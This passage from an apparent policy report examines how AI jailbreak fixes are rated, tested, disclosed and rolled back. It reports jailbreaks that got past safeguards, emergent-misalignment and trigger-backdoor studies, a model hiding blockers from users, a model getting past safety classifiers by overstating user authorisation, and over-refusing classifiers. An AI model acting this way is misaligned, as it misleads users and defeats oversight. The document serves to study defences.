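An assessor scores four things. Capability gain, $g$, is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Breadth, $b$, is the number of different tasks it works on. Ease of weaponisation, $w$, is high if an attacker needs little effort or skill to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability, $d$, is high if the technique is easy to obtain. The total determines a provisional level, which acts as a minimum:

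$$\text{final level} \ge f(g + b + w + d)$$

The function $f$ converts the total into one of the five levels. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, whatever its other qualities.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw then, so a jailbreak that led a model to find it would have received a higher rating. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same output gives an attacker nothing new and the rating falls to zero. By this reasoning, Amazon's finding would rate at or near CJS-0, because Anthropic's own tests showed that other models could do the same things.

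An assessor may set the final severity level above the minimum but never below it. One permitted reason for raising it is that no near-term mitigation exists, for instance because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch. Two jailbreaks that give an attacker the same help could therefore receive different severity ratings if a classifier update can stop one but only lengthy retraining can stop the other.

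For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. These measures shorten the time needed to detect a jailbreak and start work on it, but they include no deadline for finishing the repair.

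The rating itself can also cause delay, since the promised response starts only after confirmation. In June the argument over severity began before the controls and was still going on two weeks later. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and judge its severity themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome Anthropic's severity scale but don't want developers alone to decide how it is applied, because a company that advertises strong safeguards has a reason to rate a successful attack as minor.

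## Whether a fix can be shown to work

After patching its email assistant, the company can look for three kinds of evidence that the patch works. An engineer can prove from the code that a forbidden action cannot happen, but only if the patch is in the tool harness. Testers can run a large sample of attacks and count how many succeed. Skilled people can also spend days trying to break the patched system.

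### What an engineer can prove

Suppose the harness rule lets the assistant send mail only to a list $A$ of 40 approved addresses, so that for any message $m$ it sends,

$$\text{recipients}(m) \subseteq A$$

An attacker can supply any address, but the code treats addresses in only two ways. An engineer can therefore verify how it handles every possible address by reading the comparison and confirming that all outgoing messages pass through it. CaMeL makes the same kind of guarantee about tool calls, with a more complex policy.

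The proof also assumes that the assistant has no other way of sending data out, that the 40 addresses are the right ones, and that customers run the software with the rule switched on. Someone has to check these assumptions, but the checks are routine and have definite answers. The network error that left Claude connected to the open internet during its cybersecurity tests made an assumption of this kind false.

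Anyone with access to the system prompt can read a new line in it, but can't tell from the wording whether the model will follow it. A classifier is partly ordinary code, so an engineer can prove that the software blocks every answer scoring above the threshold, but not that a harmful answer will score that high. Retrained weights contain no readable rule. To test a fix in any of these three places, the developer has to rely on sampling outputs and searching for failures.

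### Counting clean tests

Say the company retrains the model instead, tries 300 planted emails on it, and the model never asks to forward the file. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. So 300 clean tests support a claim of "under 1 per cent", and 3,000 support "under 0.1 per cent". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. They credit it to Hanley and apply it to samples of more than 30. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so one forwarded file in 300 tests would be consistent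 with a failure rate of up to about 1.6 per cent.

Showing that a control's failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. Strictly speaking, retraining the model or editing the system prompt restarts the count, because the earlier tests used different weights or a different prompt.

According to O’Reilly’s *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, the rule requires independent tests and a constant probability of failure. Tests of language models can easily break the first condition, even without an attacker. If the 3,000 emails are 100 ideas, each reworded 30 times, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, they count as only 100 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.1 per cent to 3 per cent.

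An attacker who chooses the inputs breaks the second condition. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that email $x$ fools the assistant. Testers who draw their emails from some collection $D$ estimate an average,

$$p_D = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)]$$

whereas the attacker looks for a single $x$ that makes $f(x)$ as large as possible. The average can be below 0.1 per cent even though some email works every time, provided that emails like it are rare in $D$. At an average of 0.1 per cent, the company would expect to lose at most one file if a stranger wrote to 500 employees. A stranger who had found the email that always works would get all 500.

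Persistence helps even an unskilled attacker. If each attempt has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of working, 1,000 attempts will produce at least one success 63 per cent of the time.

### "Over 99% of cases"

Anthropic's figure of over 99 per cent for its June 2026 classifier covers only "the specific technique described in the Amazon report". Someone who copies that technique will nearly always fail, but Anthropic doesn't say how many tests it ran or how much the requests varied. About 300 varied tests without a failure would support the figure, and nearly 800 would be needed if three failed.

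More tests like these wouldn't show how often the classifier stops a different technique with the same purpose, or what share of real attacks it stops. Anthropic doesn't claim to know either figure, and in the same announcement it says that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". Its evidence about unknown techniques came from people searching for them. By 30 June nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and expert researchers were still trying.

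### Looking for the failure

A search for failures can refute a claim of safety by finding just one, however many tests the system has passed. *Artificial Intelligence*, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) released in November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. GAO staff obtained a feasible plan for a physical attack from each platform in under 12 hours. Their prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals and account suspensions, but the staff got past them with common techniques. A test that scored only the first response to each prompt might have rated the same platforms highly.

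These results are weak evidence of how often the safeguards fail, and they don't support a ranking, because two platforms were tested with one kind of attack and two with a different kind. GAO also says the information was not new, but the platforms assembled it in hours, when the work might otherwise take weeks or months.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because its value depends on who was looking, for how long and with what access. The chance of a breach in the next hour also isn't constant, because people learn as they go. In Anthropic's week-long public test of February 2025, every complete success came in the last two days, so a five-day test would have recorded none. Hours of effort therefore aren't like independent tests, so the same rule doesn't apply, and 3,000 fruitless hours don't establish a rate below one breach per 1,000 hours.

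### From a test result to a safety case

A developer still has to decide whether this evidence is enough to release a model, or to keep a patched one in service. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute, breaks the decision into five steps. First, the developer writes down what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop. Second, it describes the safeguards, including those that keep the others effective over time. Third, it collects evidence from red teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks, and outsiders gather some of the evidence or review it. Fourth, it plans regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks can make earlier results out of date. Finally, it argues in writing that the evidence and the plan together are sufficient, ideally with outside review and a public version.

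The first step often starts from a company's safety framework, a public document on how it will manage catastrophic risks. Twelve companies have published one. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and examines what they commit each company to do. A vague commitment makes the remaining steps easy to pass.

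A safety case is a written argument in which a broad claim of safety rests on smaller claims that people can test. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Its top claim is that, with the safeguards in place, the expected harm stays below a set threshold.

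To test whether safeguards work, experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer pays a red team to get answers to them. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's). Each red teamer's results are plotted as a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading safeguards. Constant bans would make these curves erratic, so the developer only tells red teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A separate test of the ban system determines the size of the penalty.

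The next step converts time into risk. Let $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ be a novice's chance of success after working for time $t$ with an unguarded model, at a rate of $Q$ requests a day, and let $E(r)$ be the time needed to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests. With safeguards, the novice reaches the same chance of success later:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\tfrac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\tfrac{r}{Q}\right)$$

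Suppose a project needs 100 answers at five a day, which takes 20 days with an unguarded model. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice gets equally far only on day 60. Many people would have given up by then. The yearly risk is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the expected number of attempts per year, $D$ is the damage from a successful one, and $f(t)$ describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer compares this risk with the risk if it had never released the model.

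On this account, a patch can count as working if it makes evasion slow enough, even if it stops nothing outright. The speed of later patches is also evidence. The hypothetical developer retrains both the model and its classifiers on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours, keeps the red team working after release, and promises to correct any dangerous rise in risk within a month, a figure Clymer and colleagues call an arbitrary stand-in. They simulated the worst case, a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes every safeguard useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because a novice's project takes a long time, so a one-month response was fast enough.

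Much of the case rests on judgment. Several of its branches end in "expert assessment", and Clymer and colleagues describe the risk calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. One branch assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. They supported this assumption partly by arguing that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. That judgment was about the models of 2025 and has to be made again for each new model.

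The method also works only for harm that builds up slowly over many requests. The paper leaves faster threats as an open problem, and the email assistant faces one of them, since a single planted message can cause the loss of a file in seconds. The company is better off using the recipient check for that threat, because the check doesn't depend on an estimate of how long anyone will keep trying.

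### What government testers can examine

How well outsiders can show that a fix works depends on how much access they have. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes unusually deep access for US and UK government testers. They could test early versions of the company's classifiers before release, on models ranging from unprotected to fully guarded. They received details of the safeguards' architecture, lists of known vulnerabilities, and the content policy, including specific prohibited requests. They could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could tell how close each failed attempt had come to succeeding.

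The testers found several ways past the classifiers, including universal jailbreaks. In one case Anthropic decided that patching the individual exploit would not be enough, so it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. An ordinary user who sees only refusals would have found it much harder to give the company a reason to restructure them.

CAISI also has agreements with other developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give it models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions measures what a model could do for an attacker, which is half of what a safety case needs, but showing that a safeguard works requires testing the guarded version too. In June 2026 Anthropic promised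 to share the new safeguards it builds after a significant jailbreak, so the government can test each repair independently.

Most of this access is voluntary, and a company can withdraw it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic also paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations after Claude models acted on real systems during a UK test. Anthropic had a sensible reason to pause, but the pause left outsiders with less evidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security practices at the leading companies.

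### What everyone else can see

Members of the public can check far less, and how much they can check depends on whether the control is in the model's weights or in the surrounding system. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, so a reader can compare two versions and find the line that changed, though only testing will show what the line does.

A classifier on a company's servers offers no such comparison. Anthropic has published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block, with a note that they "might change over time", but the list only describes what the classifiers are intended to do. Outsiders can't inspect hosted weights either. A customer can rerun a fixed set of prompts every week and watch for differences, but this is still sampling, which is bad at finding rare changes. Companies also don't always announce changes to a tool harness. Goldman (2026),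 in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, recalls a wave of complaints earlier that year from developers who said quiet changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had made it worse.

Goldman's main subject is Fable 5's secret limits on help with building frontier models. Outsiders learned of the limits from a paragraph in Anthropic's own 319-page system card, not from testing, and objections began within hours of the launch. If the limits affected 0.03 per cent of traffic, as Anthropic expected, someone sampling ordinary requests at random would need about 10,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected request. People who build large models would have run into the limits much more often, but they would have seen only a disappointing answer, which models give for many reasons.

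Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Others complained that a tool should either do what the user asks or say that it won't. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for the secrecy. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one could be narrower, with very few false positives, and ready sooner. The concern about probing is reasonable, since a notice that a request has been blocked informs an attacker as well as an honest user. But the secrecy also prevents customers from noticing mistakes, and a researcher can't appeal a false positive without knowing about it. Giving independent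 testers the classifier's scores, as Anthropic had already done with CAISI and UK AISI, would allow some checking without helping every attacker, but customers still wouldn't know when an answer had been degraded.

### Reporting a fix that has failed

Someone outside the company may still find that a repaired jailbreak works again. Whether anyone else learns of it depends largely on the terms under which that person reports it. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only from people who have been accepted into a programme and have signed a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

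Some secrecy is justified because criminals can use a published jailbreak until the developer fixes it, but that reason mostly disappears once the fix is in place. Under the older custom in computer security, a researcher stayed silent for a few months and then published, so others could check whether the fix worked. A secrecy agreement with no end date prevents that check. It may also stop a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness, because the terms don't clearly allow it.

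Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Looking for harmful answers breaks the developers' usage policies, so a researcher who reports one may be admitting to a violation, and the usual legal protections for security research may not apply. A developer may also have a legal reason to ignore a report, because a written record of a known risk could later help someone sue it for negligence.

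The developer usually also decides how serious a finding is, often by criteria it hasn't published. In June 2026, a hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 soon after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic may well have been right, but with no agreed definition and no independent judge, outsiders had to choose whom to believe. Anthropic later published a draft severity scale, which sets out criteria but doesn't yet provide an independent judge to apply them.

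Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with the company, and report it to other affected developers. The programme pays nothing and covers only one kind of harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the export controls, and would like the same terms for weapons-related jailbreaks.

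They ask every developer to narrow its confidentiality agreements. Researchers would still keep prompts and harmful answers secret, but they could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, and could inform governments and other affected companies at any time. Developers should also publish their criteria for rating severity. If a company grades its own submissions, an independent expert should hear appeals. Management could overrule the expert, but each overruling would appear in published totals, so a company that habitually downgraded findings would damage its reputation.

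The proposed clearinghouse would handle most of this instead of the developers. It would vet those who submit reports, grade each finding by a common standard, and notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time. A limited embargo would give the companies time to repair their models, after which the researcher could publish and collect a reward funded jointly by the companies. The clearinghouse would publish how long fixes took, as well as the number and severity of jailbreaks, which no one outside the companies can compile today.

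Computer security has had a body like this since 1988. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute accepts reports, coordinates repairs among the affected vendors and then publishes an advisory. No single vendor can suppress a finding forever. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process. The tool is at an early stage, and AI companies can ignore the reports it sends them.

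## What else a fix breaks

Tests of a patch usually concentrate on the flaw it was meant to remove, and an overall score can hide regressions elsewhere.

Suppose the company with the email assistant keeps 100 test emails for which it knows the right response. The old version handles 95 of them correctly and the patched version handles 97. The patch has repaired all five of the old errors, but it has also introduced three new ones, on emails that the old version got right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call such new errors negative flips. The negative flip rate is their share of all $N$ test items:

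$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(\text{old version right on } i \text{ and new version wrong on } i)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Here the rate is 3 per cent and the repairs, or positive flips, come to 5 per cent, so accuracy rises by two points. A patch that repaired 2 per cent and broke nothing would produce the same rise, so the company can't tell from the totals alone which patch it has.

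Yan and colleagues found a large effect in image classifiers. Two copies of one network, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, were both 78.3 per cent accurate but disagreed on 10.4 per cent of the images. If the disagreements split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would break 5.2 per cent of cases without improving accuracy. Replacing an old network with a far more accurate one still gave a negative flip rate of about 3 per cent. A safety patch normally starts from the existing weights rather than random ones, so it should break fewer cases.

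A developer can also train against negative flips. Yan and colleagues penalized the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, with a heavier penalty on images the old model had classified correctly. When they trained the same network twice, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent and left the error rate almost unchanged. Giving the images the old model had classified correctly more weight in ordinary training reduced the negative flip rate much less, and on a second dataset it raised the rate.

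A fixed list of test items can miss some of the damage a fix does to safety controls. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes robustness negative flips, where the old model withstood deliberate tampering with an input but the new one doesn't. The email assistant might still ignore a planted instruction in its original wording but obey a rewording it used to resist. To look for losses like this, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against its model GPT-6 Astra, alongside new automated attacks.

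### Narrow training, broad changes

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found striking evidence that a small change to the weights can affect unrelated behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving the user dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o never did so on these questions.

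In a control experiment, the assistant's code was just as insecure, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class, and the training produced no such change. The implied intention behind the code therefore seems to have spread, much as the explanation behind the cheese preferences determined how Li and colleagues' models generalised. A reviewer who checked only the assistant's code would have had no reason to prefer one training set to the other. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, so a test without the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

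Turner, Soligo and colleagues got the same effect from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights. However, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI restored a model's good behaviour by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples.

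None of these training sets was a safety fix, and no developer would choose one as a fix, but a developer could create something similar by accident. For example, a developer whose model refuses too many requests from security professionals might train it on examples of attack code, with the professional context removed to save space. The control experiment suggests that the developer should keep that context.

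Ordinary releases bring milder regressions. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception". A user who isn't told about the missing file may believe that the work is complete.

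OpenAI partly repaired the regression outside the weights by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. These substantially reduce the omissions, but only for people who use Codex. A firm that builds its own agent on GPT-6.2 has to notice the problem and write its own instructions.

The new models had also become easier to jailbreak in some respects, and OpenAI responded by adjusting their threshold for refusing high-risk requests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits the company with reporting this plainly and describes the loss as partly mitigated. If the adjustment makes the models refuse more borderline requests, they will refuse some honest users. GPT-6.2 was a general upgrade that changed many things at once, so neither regression can be attributed to a particular fix.

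The same mixture appears in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released on 1 September 2026. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier Claude models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and it more often followed system prompts to assert a falsehood it judged fairly harmless. The safety instructions in the system prompt for Anthropic's own app improved its handling of harmful requests, so customers who don't use that prompt get less protection, as they did with the instruction on illegal drugs.

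### One line in a system prompt

A bad line in a system prompt can do as much damage as retraining. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on X about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, made without the review its rules required, that directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

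In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI traced the behaviour to an update that had restored old instructions to the bot's prompt. Lines telling it not to fear offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human together led it to echo extremist posts. xAI identified these lines by removing instructions and testing the results. It reported that the faulty update had been live for 16 hours and had nothing to do with the underlying model.

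Neither edit was meant to fix a safety flaw, and the May instruction was political from the start. But each line of the July edit looked like style advice, and a reviewer could have read them all without predicting the outcome.

Reviewers at Anthropic had more warning and still missed a smaller problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made the coding agent worse in the spring of 2026. For one of them, engineers added a line to the prompt because Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words for a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests showed no regression, and Anthropic released the line with the model on 16 April.

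Anthropic was already investigating complaints about quality, and its engineers removed lines from the prompt to find out what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. The line had apparently lowered quality in combination with other changes to the prompt, so a test of that line alone might not have revealed the problem.

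InfoQ (2026) attributes the failure partly to a set of tests too narrow to detect a loss of this size. Negative flips help to show how many tests that takes. Let $b$ be the share of tasks that a change breaks and $c$ the share that it repairs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the net loss at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, a developer who runs both versions on the same tasks needs roughly

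$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

tasks. If the change breaks 6 per cent and repairs 3 per cent, that is about 780. If the developer gives each version a different set of tasks, and the success rate falls from 70 to 67 per cent, it needs about 3,800 for each. Repeated tests on the same tasks also show which ones broke.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt. For changes that might make the agent less capable, it also adds a waiting period and a gradual rollout. These precautions are sensible, but they reduce the speed that makes prompts attractive for fixes.

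Safety instructions can have unexpected effects too. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) tested all 48 combinations of four safety instructions and three filter settings on a small open model. With no filter, adding an instruction to resist jailbreaks left their success rate at 98 per cent but raised the share of harmless prompts that led to an answer flagged as harmful from 42 to 54 per cent. Adding a second instruction, about role-play, lowered that share to 32 per cent.

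The rise from 42 to 54 per cent is only suggestive. It amounts to six of the 50 prompts, which could be chance, and the classifier that did the flagging was also the filter in other settings. But the rise fits the experience with Claude Code, where the effect of a line depended on the lines around it.

### More false positives

The usual regression from a classifier patch is a rise in false positives. The percentages look small. If a patch raises the false positive rate from 0.5 to 1 per cent, the extra number of blocked requests in every million harmless ones is

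$$1{,}000{,}000 \times (0.01 - 0.005) = 5{,}000$$

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many attacks the patch stops. If it stops 20 more attacks over the same period, it blocks 250 harmless requests for each one. Many people would accept that to prevent help with a weapon, but not to prevent a rude joke.

False positives disrupt agents more than chatbots, because one task may involve many checks. If a task takes 50 steps and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of a false positive, the classifier interrupts 22 per cent of tasks. At 1 per cent, it interrupts 39 per cent. Real errors cluster in certain subjects, so most tasks would be interrupted less often than this and a few would be interrupted repeatedly.

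The clustering also makes averages misleading. A security practitioner told SecurityBrief that legitimate security prompts triggered Fable 5's safeguards significantly more often than you would expect from Anthropic's launch figure of under 5 per cent. The safeguards often sent requests to the weaker model because of routine terms such as CVEs, the public reference numbers for known software flaws. Both accounts can be right, because an average of 5 per cent could mean that the safeguards interrupt 1 per cent of sessions for nine-tenths of users and 41 per cent for the rest.

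A safeguard that blocks defenders can delay their response to an attack. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face investigated, its usual cloud-based model refused the forensic request. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response. Bianco, who writes for the security firm Cisco Talos, argues that defenders should keep a less restricted model in reserve. If many do, some of the work that a strict safeguard blocks will move to systems where the developer has no safeguards to patch.

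The classifier that Anthropic retrained in June 2026 had added to the problem by flagging more routine coding. The company's 7 August update to Fable 5's biology classifier eased the problem. Blocking almost all biology queries at launch had let Anthropic release the model for other uses without waiting weeks or months for a more precise classifier. It wanted a wide block because harmful and beneficial biology can look alike. For example, researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

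To narrow the block, staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. They also checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research questions. These changes led to the 85 per cent fall in diverted biology requests that Anthropic measured in tests across its products.

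Fable 5 should now usually respond itself when someone asks it to interpret a lab result, explain a symptom or help with a biology course, and doctors should get more help with clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic concedes that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. A separate Anthropic programme gives vetted life scientists looser safeguards.

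For every 1,000 biology requests the old classifier diverted, the new one would divert about 150. Those 150 would include both harmless requests and dual-use requests that Anthropic means to block, so the 85 per cent drop in diverted requests isn't the drop in the false positive rate. The announcement also gives no figure for harmful requests that get through. Without one, nobody outside the company can tell whether access widened only because the classifier became more accurate or partly because it misses more harmful requests.

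Fable 5.1 brought a similar improvement in cybersecurity. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports the company's figure of a 60 per cent cut in false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) is more cautious, reporting roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Axios also reports 85 per cent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. This probably refers to the August improvement, since the system card describes Fable 5.1's biology safeguards as the same ones Anthropic deployed with Fable 5.

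Part of the 60 per cent comes from a change of policy. Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, but not write code to exploit them. If requests to find vulnerabilities had made up 30 of every 100 unwanted blocks, allowing them would remove those 30 without making the classifier any better at judging the other 70. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 has a wider safety margin because the model is more capable, and its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

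Customers had noticed the false positives. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

### Rules that block ordinary work

A new rule in the tool harness breaks any legitimate work that relied on the action it forbids. Under the approved-address rule, an automatic report scheduled to go to a new auditor at midnight will wait until the office opens. If the company cuts off web access instead, the assistant can no longer check a supplier's opening hours.

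The company can count much of this damage before it switches the rule on, by applying the rule to last month's sent mail and listing the messages it would have stopped. If 5 per cent of 2,000 weekly messages went to unlisted addresses, staff should expect to approve about 100 a week, and fewer as the list grows. A developer can test a new classifier on recorded traffic in the same way, but someone then has to judge which blocked requests were harmless. Retraining the weights or changing the prompt may alter every answer slightly, and someone has to judge whether each difference is an improvement.

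These advantages apply to rules that allow or refuse an action. Other harness code controls what the model reads or how long it reasons, and a mistake there can make any answer worse. The remaining two changes in Anthropic's Claude Code report were to code of this kind. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long pauses had made the program seem frozen. Users found the agent less intelligent, and most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. The company reversed the change on 7 April.

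On 26 March, Anthropic engineers released code to delete old reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. It was meant to run once, when the user returned, but a bug made it run again at every later turn. Claude kept working while losing the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive, and chose odd tools. The code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and everyday use by staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

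Both faults were in specific places in ordinary software, so they were probably easy to repair. Finding the bug was hard because users saw only its effect on the model's work, which varies anyway. InfoQ describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, with more than 234,000 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing first. Anthropic's explanation doesn't confirm every claim in the audit.

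A block may also lead an agent to try to get around it. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around a safety classifier or a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, and others in which the model launched helper agents with permission checks off, together made up less than 0.01 per cent of the outputs Anthropic monitored. The model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a separate goal. An email assistant that can't send a file to a new client might put it on a public file-sharing page instead, if the harness allows that. So anyone who adds a rule also has to check for other actions that would achieve the same result.

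### Undoing a fix

The four places differ in how far the damage from a bad fix can spread and in what it costs to undo.

| Place | What a bad fix can disturb | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any behaviour, in every product that uses the new version | Restore the old weights and lose the rest of the update |
| System prompt | Any answer, in products that use the prompt | Delete the line |
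| Classifier | Which requests and answers get through | Restore the old classifier or move the threshold |
| Tool harness: permissions | The actions that the rule covers | Edit the rule or switch it off |
| Tool harness: what the model reads | Any answer in that product | Correct the code |

A faulty weight update does the most widespread damage, though customers who have pinned an older version avoid it until they switch. Reverting the update can still be quick, as when OpenAI restored GPT-4o's previous weights in about a day. To keep the rest of the update, a developer can retrain the model, which may cause new negative flips, or use a prompt to mask the fault, as OpenAI did in Codex.

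A prompt line that is harmless with one model can also be harmful with a new one. Anthropic adjusts Claude Code's prompt and software before each release because every model behaves slightly differently. It now tells staff to apply a model-specific change only to the model that needs it. If a developer restores old weights but keeps the newer prompt, the pairing may be untested.

Withdrawing a safety fix to undo its side effects usually reopens the flaw. Anthropic could delete the word limits from Claude Code's prompt and lose only the shorter answers, but if it had withdrawn the June classifier to help coders, Amazon's technique would have worked again. The developer then needs a narrower fix that keeps the protection and restores the lost function. This can take weeks even with a small model that is fairly easy to retrain, as it did with the biology classifier.

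Permission rules allow the narrowest repairs. If a rule stops the email assistant from writing to a new client, someone can add that client's address to the allowed list, and nothing changes for any other address.

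## Whether a fix holds when attackers adapt

A patch can pass its tests and break nothing, yet stop working within days because someone changes the attack. Suppose the company with the email assistant trains its classifier on the outsider's message. The classifier will block copies of that message, and probably copies with a different file name. It may miss the same request written in a different style, and there is no particular reason to expect it to catch an attack based on a different idea. An adaptive attacker will look for whatever still gets through.

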